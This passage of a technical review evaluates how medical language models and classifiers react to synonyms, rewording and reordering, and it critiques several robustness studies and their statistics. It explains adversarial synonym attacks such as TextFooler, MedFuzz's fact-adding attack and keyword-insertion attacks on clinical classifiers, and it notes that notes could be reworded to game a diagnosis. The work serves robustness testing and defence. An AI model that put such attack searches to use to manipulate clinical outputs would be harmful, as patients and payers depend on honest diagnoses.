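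The experiment by Liang and colleagues is newer but uses a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which they fine-tuned to predict whether two drugs interact. They took 556 drug pairs for which the fine-tuning data contained no interactions, and replaced both names with other names from DrugBank, a drug database. In one version of the test, the model received only the names. In the other, it also received facts about each drug, such as the enzymes that break it down, and these facts stayed the same when the names changed.

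| Input | Same answer under both names | Average change in the probability of "yes" | AUC, standard names | AUC, other names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 73.0% | 0.229 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Names and facts | 84.6% | 0.125 | 0.771 | 0.753 |

The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen interacting pair than to a pair with no recorded interaction, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

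Liang and colleagues call the overall change modest, which is reasonable for the AUC when the model also had the facts. With names alone, however, 27% of the answers changed. Two coin tosses would agree half the time, so 73% agreement is not high for a yes-or-no question. The model scored each pair without random sampling, so sampling did not cause the changes.

They conclude that the better version does not depend on memorised drug names. This seems right, but it does not show that the model recognises the other names. In another test, they replaced the drug names with placeholders and left the facts in place. This changed the probability of "yes" by 0.112 on average, about as much as the synonyms did, although on a different selection of pairs. The model may have been fairly stable because it made little use of any name. A tester could check this by replacing the names with those of unrelated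 drugs. If the answers changed no more than they did with true synonyms, the model would not be using the names to identify the drugs.

### Typing errors and missing words

Some studies of input variation do not test synonyms. In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested typing errors, removed words and homophones, such as "decease" for "disease", and left abbreviations and reordering to future work.

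Their main finding is that performance stayed stable (a fall of less than 5%) or improved in 151 of 270 comparisons. Some of these results suggest that the models tolerate misspelled input, but they give no direct evidence about replacing "dyspnea" with "breathlessness". The 270 comparisons also count many results more than once, because each task and model has nine conditions (three edits at three strengths), and each condition is scored on three or four related measures, such as accuracy and F1.

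An improved score can be misleading. In one example, a medical abstract about gallbladder cancer had the label "digestive system disease", but the model chose "neoplasm" (a tumour). After the edits, the model chose the expected label and its score improved, because damage to words such as "carcinoma" and "cancer" had removed the most important fact in the text.

### Small declines on MedMCQA

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, a paper by Mahdi Alkaeed from June 2026, does include synonyms. It tested five models on MedMCQA exam questions, with 100 samples in each of three conditions: unedited, "lexical" edits and "syntactic" edits. Its abstract concludes that models cope with simple word swaps but often break down when the syntax changes. These are the response rates behind that claim:

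| Model | Unedited | Lexical edits | Syntactic edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 99.23% | 96.12% | 94.20% |
| Llama3 | 99.43% | 96.23% | 94.81% |
| ClinicalBERT | 99.04% | 96.28% | 93.23% |
| BioLlama3 | 99.12% | 96.10% | 93.30% |
| BioBERT | 98.11% | 95.67% | 93.43% |

The losses are 2.4 to 3.2 points for lexical edits and 4.6 to 5.8 points for syntactic ones. Every response rate in the table is between 0.9 and 1.0, which is "very stable" on the paper's scale.

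The paper is also unclear about what the response rate measures. It defines the rate as valid responses divided by all responses, so a clear but wrong diagnosis would count as valid, but in a worked example a wrong diagnosis counts as a failure. In its conclusion, the paper describes the same decline, from 98–99% to 94–95%, as a loss of accuracy, but its results table has no row for accuracy. An accuracy of 99% on these exam questions would be a remarkable result for GPT-3.5.

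The paper reports figures for ClinicalBERT and BioBERT but does not explain how it obtained any responses from them. Both are encoders, and the paper used them without fine-tuning, so they had no trained output layer and could not write explanations. Yet the paper reports that ClinicalBERT followed the instructions in 97.45% of its valid responses, and in the worked example those instructions ask for an answer and an explanation in a set format.

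The comparison between words and syntax fails for a simpler reason. Both conditions consist mainly of substitutions. The "syntactic" algorithm replaces each medical term with the closest related term it finds, and rephrasing the sentence is an optional last step. The syntactic condition also allows looser matches, which may change the meaning. A larger decline there could therefore come from worse synonyms, so it isn't evidence that reordering findings does more harm than renaming them.

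The other measures don't clearly support the claim either. Two of them compare the wording of the model's response with a reference answer, so they can fall even when the diagnosis is right. On the Universal Sentence Encoder score, GPT-3.5 and Llama3 did slightly better with syntactic edits than with lexical ones (89.61 against 88.07 for GPT-3.5). The paper also names BioLlama3 as the most robust model, but its scores fell the most of the five models from unedited questions to syntactic edits on three of the four measures, though by a narrow margin.

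With 100 questions, differences this small are hard to separate from chance. If the conditions used different questions, an exact test comparing 99 valid responses with 94 gives p = 0.12, and comparing 99 with 96 gives p = 0.37. All five models declined under both kinds of edit, which makes chance less likely, but they may all have answered the same questions, and the same few questions may have caused the declines. The paper reports no confidence intervals. A rate such as 99.23% also cannot be a share of 100 single answers, so it must come from some averaging that the paper does not describe.

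The abstract also lists changed diagnoses and incorrect dosages as risks, but the results include no count of either. The only evidence of a changed diagnosis is one example, in which a model switches from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) after a syntactic edit. If the three conditions used the same 100 questions, the existing answers would have been enough to calculate the flip rate.

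## Checking that an edit kept the meaning

Synonym lists and language-model rewrites can both change the facts, and then a changed diagnosis may be correct rather than a failure.

Some bad edits barely affect the meaning. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* replaces "auscultation" with "stethoscope", which could turn "auscultation reveals wheezing" into "stethoscope reveals wheezing". A doctor would still understand that the patient wheezes, but if the model's ranking changes, the cause may be the odd English rather than the use of a synonym.

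An example from Burger is harder to judge. The edit changed a patient's "a lot of heartburn" to "a batch of indigestion". Heartburn is a burning feeling behind the breastbone and suggests acid reflux. Indigestion can also mean fullness or discomfort in the upper abdomen, so the edited history is vaguer. "Heartburn" influenced the prediction more than any other word before the edit, while "indigestion" ranked only fifth after it. This drop isn't clearly a fault, because a good model should give a vaguer word less weight, but it is harder to justify "batch" ranking fourth.

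Replacing "has" with "denies" in "the patient has chest pain" reverses the finding. Any attentive reader would notice the change, but the most common automatic check can fail to detect it.

### Similarity scores and negation

That check uses an embedding model, a network trained to give texts with similar content similar vectors. The software computes the cosine of the angle between the vectors u and v of the two texts,

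cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 if they point in the same direction, and keeps the edit if the cosine is above a threshold. Alkaeed and colleagues warn that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" may score highly. They give no score for this pair, but other researchers have measured the effect of negation on everyday sentences.

In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models gave the negation a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both 0.95. The models did better across all the sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, scoring the paraphrase higher 77% of the time. For pairs rated as roughly similar, however, the negation scored higher 52% of the time.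 A similarity threshold low enough to accept most good paraphrases will therefore also accept many negations.

Negation can be even harder to detect in long texts. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two versions of a long sentence about research grants that differ only in the words "very well". Their similarity is 0.96, and it rises to 0.98 when one of them is negated. In a case description of several paragraphs, a single "denies" is an even smaller part of the text. Comparing the texts one finding at a time should help, but other changes in meaning also cause problems. *QureRadEmbed* (2026), on radiology reports, points out that the training of general embedding models does not specify how much a mismatch in side, severity or measurement should matter. Such a check can score a left-sided and a right-sided fracture as almost identical.

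### How often automatic synonyms change the meaning

The best-known measurements of whether edits keep the meaning come from film and business reviews. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two programs that replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier's prediction changes. In one edit, TextFooler changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

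For each program and dataset, Morris and colleagues took 100 edits that had fooled the classifier and asked ten people per edit whether the changes preserved the original meaning. People answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the researchers proposed an average of at least 4 as the standard. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's averaged 2.70.

Later papers often misquote this study. It found that 38% of edits introduced grammatical errors, as counted by a grammar checker. Alkaeed and colleagues cite that figure in one place as the share of edits that changed the meaning, and elsewhere give 10–15% for changed meaning and 45% for grammar. The original study reports average ratings for meaning, not a percentage of failed edits.

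Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter. They required a cosine of at least 0.9 between the swapped words and 0.98 between the sentences, and rejected edits that added grammatical errors. The average rating rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on the three review datasets, and the share of texts for which the program could fool the classifier fell sharply:

| Dataset | Original TextFooler | Stricter version |
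|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The word threshold mattered most. Without it, the success rate on these datasets rose back to between 53% and 87%, whereas removing the grammar check raised it by about 1 point at most. Much of the classifier's apparent fragility therefore came from words that weren't synonyms. Some of the drop in success rate must also come from the stricter rules rejecting good edits, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

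The wording of the question put to human judges also matters. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two sentences "similar" if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, asked judges whether the texts were similar. It also found that people gave the original and edited versions the same label in 92% of the short film reviews, but, as with CheckList's edits, an edit can change the meaning without changing the label. When *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) asked people about individual word swaps, only 22–24% of TextFooler's swaps scored above 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

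None of these texts is clinical, and both programs choose the edits that most damage the classifier's performance. A tester who takes synonyms from a medical vocabulary should keep the meaning more often, but still has to check for loose synonyms, such as "deafness" for "hearing impairment".

### Entailment in both directions

Natural language inference is a more demanding check. An inference model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and gives probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neutral that add up to one. Entailment means the hypothesis must be true if the premise is, contradiction means it must be false, and neutral means it could be either. "The patient has crushing chest pain" entails "the patient has chest pain", contradicts "the patient denies chest pain" and is neutral towards "the patient has nausea".

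A one-way test is not enough. If an edit deletes "no fever" from the description of the 58-year-old with chest pain, the original still entails the shorter version. The shorter version doesn't entail the original, because the patient might have a fever. Testing from original to edit catches added facts, and testing from edit to original catches lost ones. Alkaeed and colleagues therefore require

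e(x → x′) ≥ 0.85 and e(x′ → x) ≥ 0.85,

where x is the original question, x′ is the edited one and e is the probability of entailment. The probability of contradiction must also stay below a second threshold in both directions. The paper gives no value for it, but this hardly matters. If entailment has a probability of at least 0.85, contradiction can't exceed 0.15, so the second threshold has an effect only if it is lower than that.

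An edit was accepted if at least two of three inference models passed it. Only one model had been trained on medical text, including sentence pairs based on hospital notes. The other two were trained on general English, and together they could pass an edit that the medical model rejected. I would discard any edit that the medical model rejects, at least when the edit replaces medical terms.

Alkaeed and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.85 by trying values from 0.70 to 0.90 and using two language models, GPT-5.2 and MedLLaMA3, to check whether the variants that passed had kept their meaning. The number of approved variants levelled off between 0.85 and 0.90. The next stage used the same two models to judge the edits, so approval there is not independent evidence that the threshold works.

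### From 2,000 variants to 1,761

The experiment began with 100 questions each from MedQA and DiagnosisQA, two sets of multiple-choice medical questions. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each question in ten ways: expanding abbreviations, adding abbreviations, switching from clinical to lay language, switching from lay to clinical language, reordering the syntax, changing active sentences to passive, rephrasing the question, changing the documentation style, changing the format and cutting redundant words. The instructions prohibited changing numbers, negation, timing, side of the body, severity, drugs or doses.

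Two language-model judges and one clinician then independently reviewed every variant that passed the inference test:

| Stage | MedQA | DiagnosisQA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini wrote | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Inference models passed | 890 | 886 | 1,776 |
| Language-model judges accepted | 878 | 875 | 1,753 |
| Clinician accepted | 883 | 878 | 1,761 |

Finally, the clinician looked again at the 23 variants that the language-model judges had rejected, and reinstated eight. The final set has 1,761 variants, the same number that the clinician had accepted in the first round, so the judges seem to have made no difference to it.

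The clinician accepted 99.2% of the variants that the inference models passed, which is good evidence that few obvious errors got through. It doesn't show how many valid edits the models rejected, because the clinician never saw the 224 variants that failed. It also doesn't show how much the filter improved the set, because almost any filter would have produced a similar acceptance rate if GPT-4o-mini made few mistakes.

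Some variants may also have been copies of the original. GPT-4o-mini had to leave a question unchanged if it couldn't apply an edit safely, for example if there was no abbreviation to expand. The software retried up to three times when a variant was too close to the original, but Alkaeed and colleagues don't report how many copies remained. An exact copy passes every check and can't change the model's answer, so copies would make the models look more stable than they are.

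### How stable the sixteen models were

Alkaeed and colleagues gave the final set to 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, seven of them general-purpose and nine medical. The test used no random sampling.

On average, a rewording changed a model's answer 7–16% of the time on DiagnosisQA and 7–17% of the time on MedQA. For 18–34% of the DiagnosisQA questions and 15–37% of the MedQA questions, the model was right on at least one wording and wrong on another. Qwen2.5-1.5B had the lowest such share, 15% on MedQA, but it answered only 29% of the original MedQA questions correctly. This share doesn't include changes from one wrong answer to another, so it should always appear next to accuracy.

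The paper's heat maps show the results by kind of edit. Rephrasing the question was among the most disruptive edits on both datasets. Changing clinical language to lay language also caused many changes, especially on MedQA. Abbreviations and the switch from active to passive generally caused fewer, although unchanged copies might account for part of that. The discussion does not single out syntactic reordering, which restructures sentences but does not necessarily change the order of the symptoms.

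Medical training did not make the models reliably more stable. Alkaeed and colleagues compared seven medical models with general models of the same family and size. The table gives the difference in the share of rewordings that changed the answer, in percentage points, where a positive number means that the medical model changed its answer more often:

| General model | Medical model | DiagnosisQA | MedQA |
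|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | MedQwen2.5 | +0.9 | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | MedQwen2.5 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MedQwen2.5 | −1.3 | +5.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3-Biomedical | −1.0 | +3.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MedLLaMA3.2 | +2.2 | +2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MedLLaMA3 | +2.7 | +3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | BioMistral | −2.2 | −0.4 |

Only the 5.2-point difference is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.024). With 14 independent comparisons, chance would produce at least one p-value that low about 28% of the time, and the paper doesn't correct for this. The other results don't prove that medical training has no effect. The margin of error for the Llama 3.1 pair on MedQA is about 7 points, and the 3B Qwen models have identical accuracy and average confidence on both datasets, which suggests that medical training hardly changed the model.

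To save memory, the researchers compressed the models' weights to 4 bits, which is less precise than the usual 16. They repeated the test at 16 bits for the eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in the matched pairs. Compression made the answers less stable in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 6 points. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on 3% of the DiagnosisQA variants at 16 bits and on 7% at 4 bits. Alkaeed and colleagues call the overall effect small, but it is as large as the differences between general and medical models. On MedQA, the gap between Llama 3.1 8B and MedLLaMA3 shrinks from about 4 points to 1 at 16 bits. The gap between the 7B Qwen models remains, at 7% against 13%.

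Models' confidence was a poor guide to how stable their answers were. Models whose confidence varied more between wordings were only slightly more likely to change their answers. Confidence could also be far higher than accuracy. Mistral 7B averaged 91% confidence on MedQA but answered 38% of questions correctly. These comparisons are between models, so they don't contradict the link between small margins and changed answers within a single model.

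All 16 models are small by late-2026 standards and had to answer without reasoning first, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a leading chatbot would change its diagnosis.

### How faulty edits inflate a flip rate

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 edits and 10% of them accidentally change a relevant fact. The model flips on 5% of the valid edits. On the faulty ones it flips 60% of the time, in many cases correctly. These numbers are invented. The measured flip rate is

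0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5%,

more than twice the true rate. Of the 105 flips, 60 come from faulty edits.

Faulty edits can also rank a worse model above a better one, because they raise the measured flip rate most for models that respond to changed facts. Suppose a second model flips on 8% of the valid edits but only 10% of the faulty ones, because it often misses changed facts. Its measured flip rate is 8.2%, so it looks more stable than the first model even though it does worse on both kinds of edit.

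Faulty edits seem to be more common among edits that flip the classifier's output. *Double Perturbation* (2021) looked for slightly altered texts in which swapping a word for a synonym changed a sentiment classifier's output. Human readers judged that the swap kept the sentiment in 85% of the original texts but only 71% of the altered ones. A tester who checks a random sample of all edits will therefore underestimate the share of faulty edits among the flips.

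Reading every flipped pair reduces the error with little effort. In the invented example, removing the 60 faulty edits that caused flips leaves 45 flips among 940 edits, or 4.8%, close to the true 5%. The reviewer should also see some unflipped pairs, without knowing which are which, because people may look harder for mistakes when they know the answer changed.

The same arithmetic supports the results of Alkaeed and colleagues. The clinician rejected only 0.8% of the variants reviewed. Even if all of these had been kept and had changed the answer, they would have added less than 1 percentage point to the average instability of 7–17%. Faulty edits could explain most of the instability only if the clinician had missed a great many.

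### What the filters cannot settle

A strict filter tends to keep the mildest edits. If an inference model fails to match "dyspnea" with "breathlessness", it will reject a valid swap between them. The diagnosing model may have the same gap, in which case the filter removes the edits that would have exposed it. The 11% of variants that failed the inference test may include many such edits. Alkaeed and colleagues break the rejections down by dataset but not by type of edit, so readers can't tell whether swaps involving lay terms were rejected most often. The clinician could have answered this by reviewing a sample of the rejected variants.

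One clinician also can't show how far experts disagree. In the study by Morris and colleagues, the most popular of the five ratings attracted on average only about half of the ten judges, and those were reviews that anyone can understand. Adding a second clinician would help, but the raw agreement between them would say little if both accepted nearly everything. Two people who each accept 99% of variants at random would agree 98% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

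κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If the two clinicians agreed on 98.5% of variants, kappa would be only about 0.24. Alkaeed and colleagues plan to report kappa in future work.

Planting known errors would test both the software and the reviewers more directly. Morris and colleagues suggest mixing in easy items with known answers to identify careless judges. A clinical version could include a hundred variants that change "has" to "denies", "left" to "right", or one dose to another, and count how many the software and the reviewers each catch.

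Even perfect checking leaves some differences between equivalent terms. "He has no chest pain" and "he denies chest pain" would probably pass the entailment test in both directions, but the second only reports what the patient said, and some readers take it to imply doubt. "Tummy ache" and "abdominal pain" can describe the same sensation, but the first sounds milder and suggests that a child or parent is speaking. Morris and colleagues point out that replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps a sentence's meaning but changes the correct answer if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's. Similarly, if the rest of the text doesn't give the patient's age, it is reasonable for a model to treat "tummy ache" as a sign that the patient is young. The tester should therefore state the patient's age and the symptom's severity in both versions, as well as naming the writer.

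## Searching for damaging edits and making models withstand them

A tester can apply valid edits at random or search for the one that does the most damage. The example patient's description has 96 versions, counting the original. Suppose a model ranks heart attack first in 93 of them and pulmonary embolism first in the other three. A random edit changes the diagnosis about 3% of the time, which is a fair guide to everyday variation because doctors and patients choose their words without regard to the model. A search through all 96 versions will always find one that changes the diagnosis. This matters if someone is trying to manipulate the model, such as a clinic that rewords its notes until the software returns a diagnosis that pays better.

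### How a synonym attack works

With longer texts and more synonyms, nobody can try every version, so attack programs take a shortcut. TextFooler, which *Is BERT Really Robust?* introduced, is the standard example. It needs the model's scores but not its internal workings, and it proceeds in three steps:

1. It deletes each word in turn and notes how far the score of the correct label falls. This ranks the words by influence.
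2. For the most influential word, it collects up to 50 words with similar vectors. It keeps those that are the same part of speech and leave the sentence similar enough to the original.
3. It tries each substitute. If one changes the label, the attack is over. If none does, it keeps the substitute that lowers the score most and moves on to the next word.

Most of the damage comes from searching for which words to replace. BERT classified 86.0% of short film reviews correctly before the attack and 11.5% after it. When the program picked the words at random but still chose the most harmful substitutes for them, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. On news articles, accuracy was 94.2% before the attack, 12.5% with the full search and 80.8% with randomly picked words. Choosing the substitutes at random too would presumably do even less damage.

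Many of the damaging edits also work on only one model. When the researchers gave longer film reviews that had fooled one of three models to the other two, those models still classified 75–90% of them correctly. On sentence pairs, the range was 49–68%. An edit that exploits a quirk of one network is unlikely to appear in a hospital note by chance. As the previous section described, many of TextFooler's substitutes also change the meaning, so even the worst-case figures need checking.

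### Three attacks on medical text

An early attack on medical text classifiers, in *How Robust is Your Automatic Diagnosis Model?* (2019), targeted deep learning models that assign diagnoses to MIMIC notes. A note can have several correct diagnoses, so an attacker must choose whether to remove a correct one, add a false one or do both. According to the abstract, the attack can "easily alter" the predictions while preserving the medical meaning. The abstract does not report how much performance dropped, so it is hard to judge how fragile the models were.

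Maulana, Basuki and Wardhana (2025), in *Exploiting vulnerabilities of machine learning models in medical text*, used TextFooler on descriptions of lung patients in eight categories. They attacked three models with 1,000 texts each: MedBERT, a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees) and a "stacked" classifier that combines three conventional models. They also tried a variant of TextFooler in which BERT suggests the substitutes. These are the accuracies:

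| Model | Before the attack | After TextFooler | After the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedBERT | 99.97% | 14.6% | 64.7% |
| Random forest | 99.98% | 72.3% | 82.2% |
| Stacked classifier | 99.98% | 94.6% | 95.9% |

MedBERT's accuracy drops sharply, but the study is weak. The original texts contain nonsense such as "I snatchy have pain in my chest", and Maulana and colleagues call the near-perfect starting accuracy unrealistic. They suspect overfitting or overlap between the training and test data. The attack's success rate against MedBERT is also inconsistently reported, as 76.8% in the abstract and 85.4% in the results table.

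The edits are also poor. In one successful attack, "mucus" became "pus" and "I feel very tired" became "I smell much weary". The predicted category changed from obstructive lung disease to one that includes infections. Coughing up pus suggests an infection, so the new prediction was partly reasonable.

The stacked classifier's 94.6% doesn't prove that it is robust either. TextFooler left some texts unchanged because it found nothing worth replacing. This can happen when deleting one word barely changes a model's score, which leaves the search without guidance even if damaging edits exist. An attack gives only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst valid edit, and a better search might lower that bound. For MedBERT, changing how the program finds substitutes moved the result by 50 percentage points.

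*Towards Adversarial Attacks for Clinical Document Classification* (Fatehi, Alasad and Alawad, 2023) describes attacks on a convolutional network, an older type of model that looks for short patterns of neighbouring words. The network sorted 1,272 documents from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a US research programme, into 25 cancer types. Adding the word "breast" three times to the end of every document cut the network's micro-F1, which equals accuracy when each document has one label, from 0.962 to 0.234. Scattering the three copies at random cut it only to 0.719, perhaps because three in a row form a stronger pattern.

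This attack shows that the network relied heavily on a few keywords. It doesn't measure sensitivity to synonyms, because it adds a stray "breast" rather than replacing a word with a synonym. In another version, the researchers replaced every cancer type named in the text with "breast", which changes the facts, and the score fell to 0.377.

### Why MedFuzz is a different kind of test

In *MedFuzz*, Ness, Matton and colleagues (2024) also searched for edits that make a model fail, but their edits add facts about the patient rather than reword the question. For each of 1,181 MedQA questions, GPT-4 had five attempts to add patient characteristics that would lead the target model to choose a wrong option. It had access to the correct answer and to the target model's reasoning and confidence, and was instructed not to change the correct answer.

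One case describes a six-year-old boy with sickle cell disease. The attacker added that his parents came from a region where haemoglobin C, another inherited blood variant, is more common, and that his sibling had alpha-thalassemia, another blood disorder. The model switched its answer to haemoglobin C. Ness and colleagues acknowledge that the family details make the wrong options somewhat more likely, so a good model should raise their scores. The model's mistake was ranking haemoglobin C above sickle cell disease despite the curved cells in the boy's blood sample.

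MedFuzz tests whether stereotypes and weak evidence can mislead a model. Its edits keep only the correct answer the same, so the condition f(T(x)) = f(x) doesn't apply. After five attempts to mislead them, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored close to the human exam average of 76.6%.

The study also illustrates a problem with any search against a model that samples its words. Because the attack stops at the first wrong answer, it can count a chance error as a success. If a model answers wrongly 10% of the time by chance, five attempts will produce a wrong answer in 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of cases even if the edits have no effect.

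To test whether individual attacks had succeeded by chance, Ness and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 control versions of the added text, with the same sentence structure but harmless content. For example, "immigrants from a region where HbC is more prevalent" became "researchers in a region where malaria is more prevalent". They then measured how often a control changed the probability of the correct answer as much as the attack had. None of the 30 controls did so in the sickle cell case, but 10% to 63% did in the other cases they report, so most of these hand-picked successes were hard to distinguish from chance. Synonym attacks could be tested in the same way, using controls that replace an equal number of words with randomly chosen valid synonyms.

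### Training on reworded and shuffled copies

The simplest remedy is to train the model on more varied reports. Sadi and colleagues did this for their four encoders, which diagnose synthetic DDXPlus patients. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase 40% of the sentences in 15% of the training reports. In another 15%, they replaced anatomical terms with related terms from SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary, using a list that a doctor had verified. The table compares F1 without and with these changes. F1 combines the share of listed diseases that are correct (precision) with the share of correct diseases that the model lists (recall).

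| Encoder | Standard test | Typing errors added | Medical history cut | 100 rewritten cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 97.4 → 97.3 | 93.7 → 93.8 | 96.9 → 96.7 | 63.7 → 70.0 |
| DistilBERT | 97.0 → 97.1 | 92.6 → 93.0 | 96.5 → 96.4 | 61.1 → 68.8 |
| RoBERTa | 97.3 → 97.3 | 94.5 → 94.9 | 96.7 → 96.8 | 65.3 → 68.4 |
| Clinical BERT | 97.4 → 97.3 | 93.6 → 93.9 | 96.7 → 96.9 | 64.7 → 70.1 |

The only large gains, of 3 to 8 points, were on 100 cases that the researchers wrote with a doctor's help. They turned first-person lists into third-person paragraphs, combined several findings in one sentence, used simpler terms and sometimes added symptoms. The result is encouraging, but it can't show how much the training helped with synonyms, and the researchers didn't test reordering separately. Even the best encoder remained about 27 points below its score on the standard test.

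Part of the gain may come from the encoders listing more diagnoses. On the rewritten cases, recall rose by 5 to 11 points, while precision fell slightly for three of the four encoders. Lowering the score threshold for listing a disease also raises recall. Sadi and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.2 instead of 0.5 improved F1 for one of the encoders trained on varied text. A lower threshold might have helped the ordinary encoders too, without new training data.

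This remedy does not make the model run more slowly, but it can teach the model to ignore real distinctions. Some replacement terms are broader than the originals, such as "upper abdomen" for "epigastric", which means the upper middle of the abdomen. Pain there and pain on the upper right suggest problems in different organs.

Training on shuffled copies can also make models less sensitive to order. In coded hospital records, events from the same moment have no true order, but software stores them in one anyway, often alphabetically. Permutation sampling draws new random orders for these events during training while keeping the visits in sequence. On MIMIC records, it improved predictions of heart failure at the next visit and made them less dependent on how the software had sorted the data.

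Shuffling whole records would discard useful information. In *Transitive Sequencing Medical Records for Mining Predictive and Interpretable Temporal Representations*, Estiri, Strasser and colleagues (2020) used sequences of diagnoses and medications, such as heart failure followed by the drug metoprolol, as predictors in patients with heart failure. According to Diagnostics World News (2020), these sequences and a second algorithm together improved the identification of patients' conditions by over 13% compared with methods that ignore time, so order may account for only part of the improvement.

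### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses the most damaging variants instead of random ones. The developer attacks the model on its own training texts, adds the altered texts that fool it to the training data with their original labels, and retrains it.

In a preliminary experiment, *Is BERT Really Robust?* found only a modest benefit. On short film reviews, BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%, and TextFooler had to replace 21.0% of the words instead of 16.7%. On sentence pairs, accuracy under attack rose from 4.0% to 8.3%.

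Producing the attacks takes a lot of computation. TextFooler ran the model an average of 166 times per short review, so attacking all 9,000 training reviews would take about 1.5 million runs.

An edit that changes a clinical fact does more harm in training than in a test. If an edit turns "mucus" into "pus", a test produces one misleading result, but a model trained on the edited text with its old label learns to ignore the difference. Developers should therefore check adversarial edits for changed facts before training on them.

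### Mapping terms to concepts

Software can replace both "dyspnea" and "breathlessness" with the same concept code before the text reaches the model, so the model doesn't have to learn that they are equivalent. If every synonym gets the right code, descriptions that differ only in synonyms become identical, and the model must give them the same scores. The hybrid appendicitis system uses a related approach, extracting a fixed set of features from the note.

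The guarantee holds only when the linking software gives a term and its synonym the same code. Suppose it does so 90% of the time. With four replaced terms, all four match in only 0.9⁴ = 66% of cases. In the other 34%, the model receives different codes for the same patient, which could change the ranking more than the original words would have. The two linking tools that Zeng and colleagues checked made many errors on short medical phrases, so 90% may be optimistic for some texts.

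Fatehi and colleagues tested a cruder method, which filters the names of the cancer types out of the text. With "breast" added three times at the end, the filter raised the network's score from 0.234 to 0.954. On unedited documents, the score fell slightly, from 0.962 to 0.954. But the filter removes exactly the words the researchers used in their attack, and another influential word could still get through.

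Concept codes also discard tone and precision. "Tummy ache" and "abdominal pain" get the same code, which removes a hint that the patient is a child and could lower accuracy if the note doesn't give an age. The software has to keep modifiers and negation, or "no crushing chest pain" becomes "chest pain".

### Models that ignore the order of items

A developer can also build a model whose output doesn't depend on the order of the items in its input. *DictLLM* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) does this for laboratory reports, in which each item is a pair such as "potassium: high". Ordinary position encodings number the tokens from the start of the text to the end. DictLLM restarts the numbering at every pair, so "potassium" still comes before "high", but a pair gets the same numbers whether it is third or tenth in the report. A separate encoder turns the reports into 64 vectors, and a language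 model uses these and the patient's description to write the diagnosis.

Guo and colleagues trained and tested DictLLM on 11,290 cases from a Chinese hospital. They shuffled the laboratory items and measured how much the text of the diagnosis changed, on a scale where 0 means identical wording and 100 means no overlap. DictLLM's output changed by 1.71, compared with 11.31 for the same language model fine-tuned on the reports as ordinary text.

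However, the ordinary version's accuracy barely changed after shuffling. Its precision on the correct diagnoses went from 51.9% to 52.2%, and its recall from 47.4% to 47.6%. Some of the 11.31 may reflect different wording, or the same diagnoses in a different order. Guo and colleagues don't report how much the output varies when the same input is run again. DictLLM's encoder should ignore order completely by design, so its remaining 1.71 probably comes from rounding or random sampling.

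DictLLM's effect on accuracy depended on the language model. With InternLM-7B, F1 on the diagnoses was 65.2, compared with 47.4 for the version that read the reports as text. With Baichuan2-7B, the scores were 64.6 and 64.5. Removing only the special position encoding lowered the InternLM score by less than 2 points, so most of the improvement must have come from other parts of the system.

DictLLM requires a new encoder trained jointly with the language model, and it works only on data that already consists of separate items. It also reduces numerical results to 13 labels, such as normal, positive or above normal, so a slightly raised value and a dangerously high one can look alike. If a report lists two potassium results without times, their order may be the only sign of whether the level is rising or falling, and DictLLM can't use that order.

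### Averaging over orders

Averaging works with any model that gives scores and needs no retraining. The software runs the model on the findings in every possible order and averages the scores for each diagnosis. For n findings,

g(x) = (1/n!) Σ f(πx), summed over all orders π,

where f gives the scores for one order and g is the average. Now suppose that someone reorders the findings by σ before the software receives them. The average becomes

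g(σx) = (1/n!) Σ f(πσx) = g(x).

The two sums are equal because combining σ with every possible order produces each order exactly once, so the reordering only changes the sequence of the runs. The average is therefore exactly invariant, however sensitive the underlying model is.

The cost is n! runs per patient, which is impractical for more than a few findings, so the software would average over m randomly chosen orders instead. If a diagnosis's score has a standard deviation of s across orders, the average has a typical error of

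s/√m.

With s = 0.10, four orders leave an error of 0.05 and sixteen leave 0.025. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

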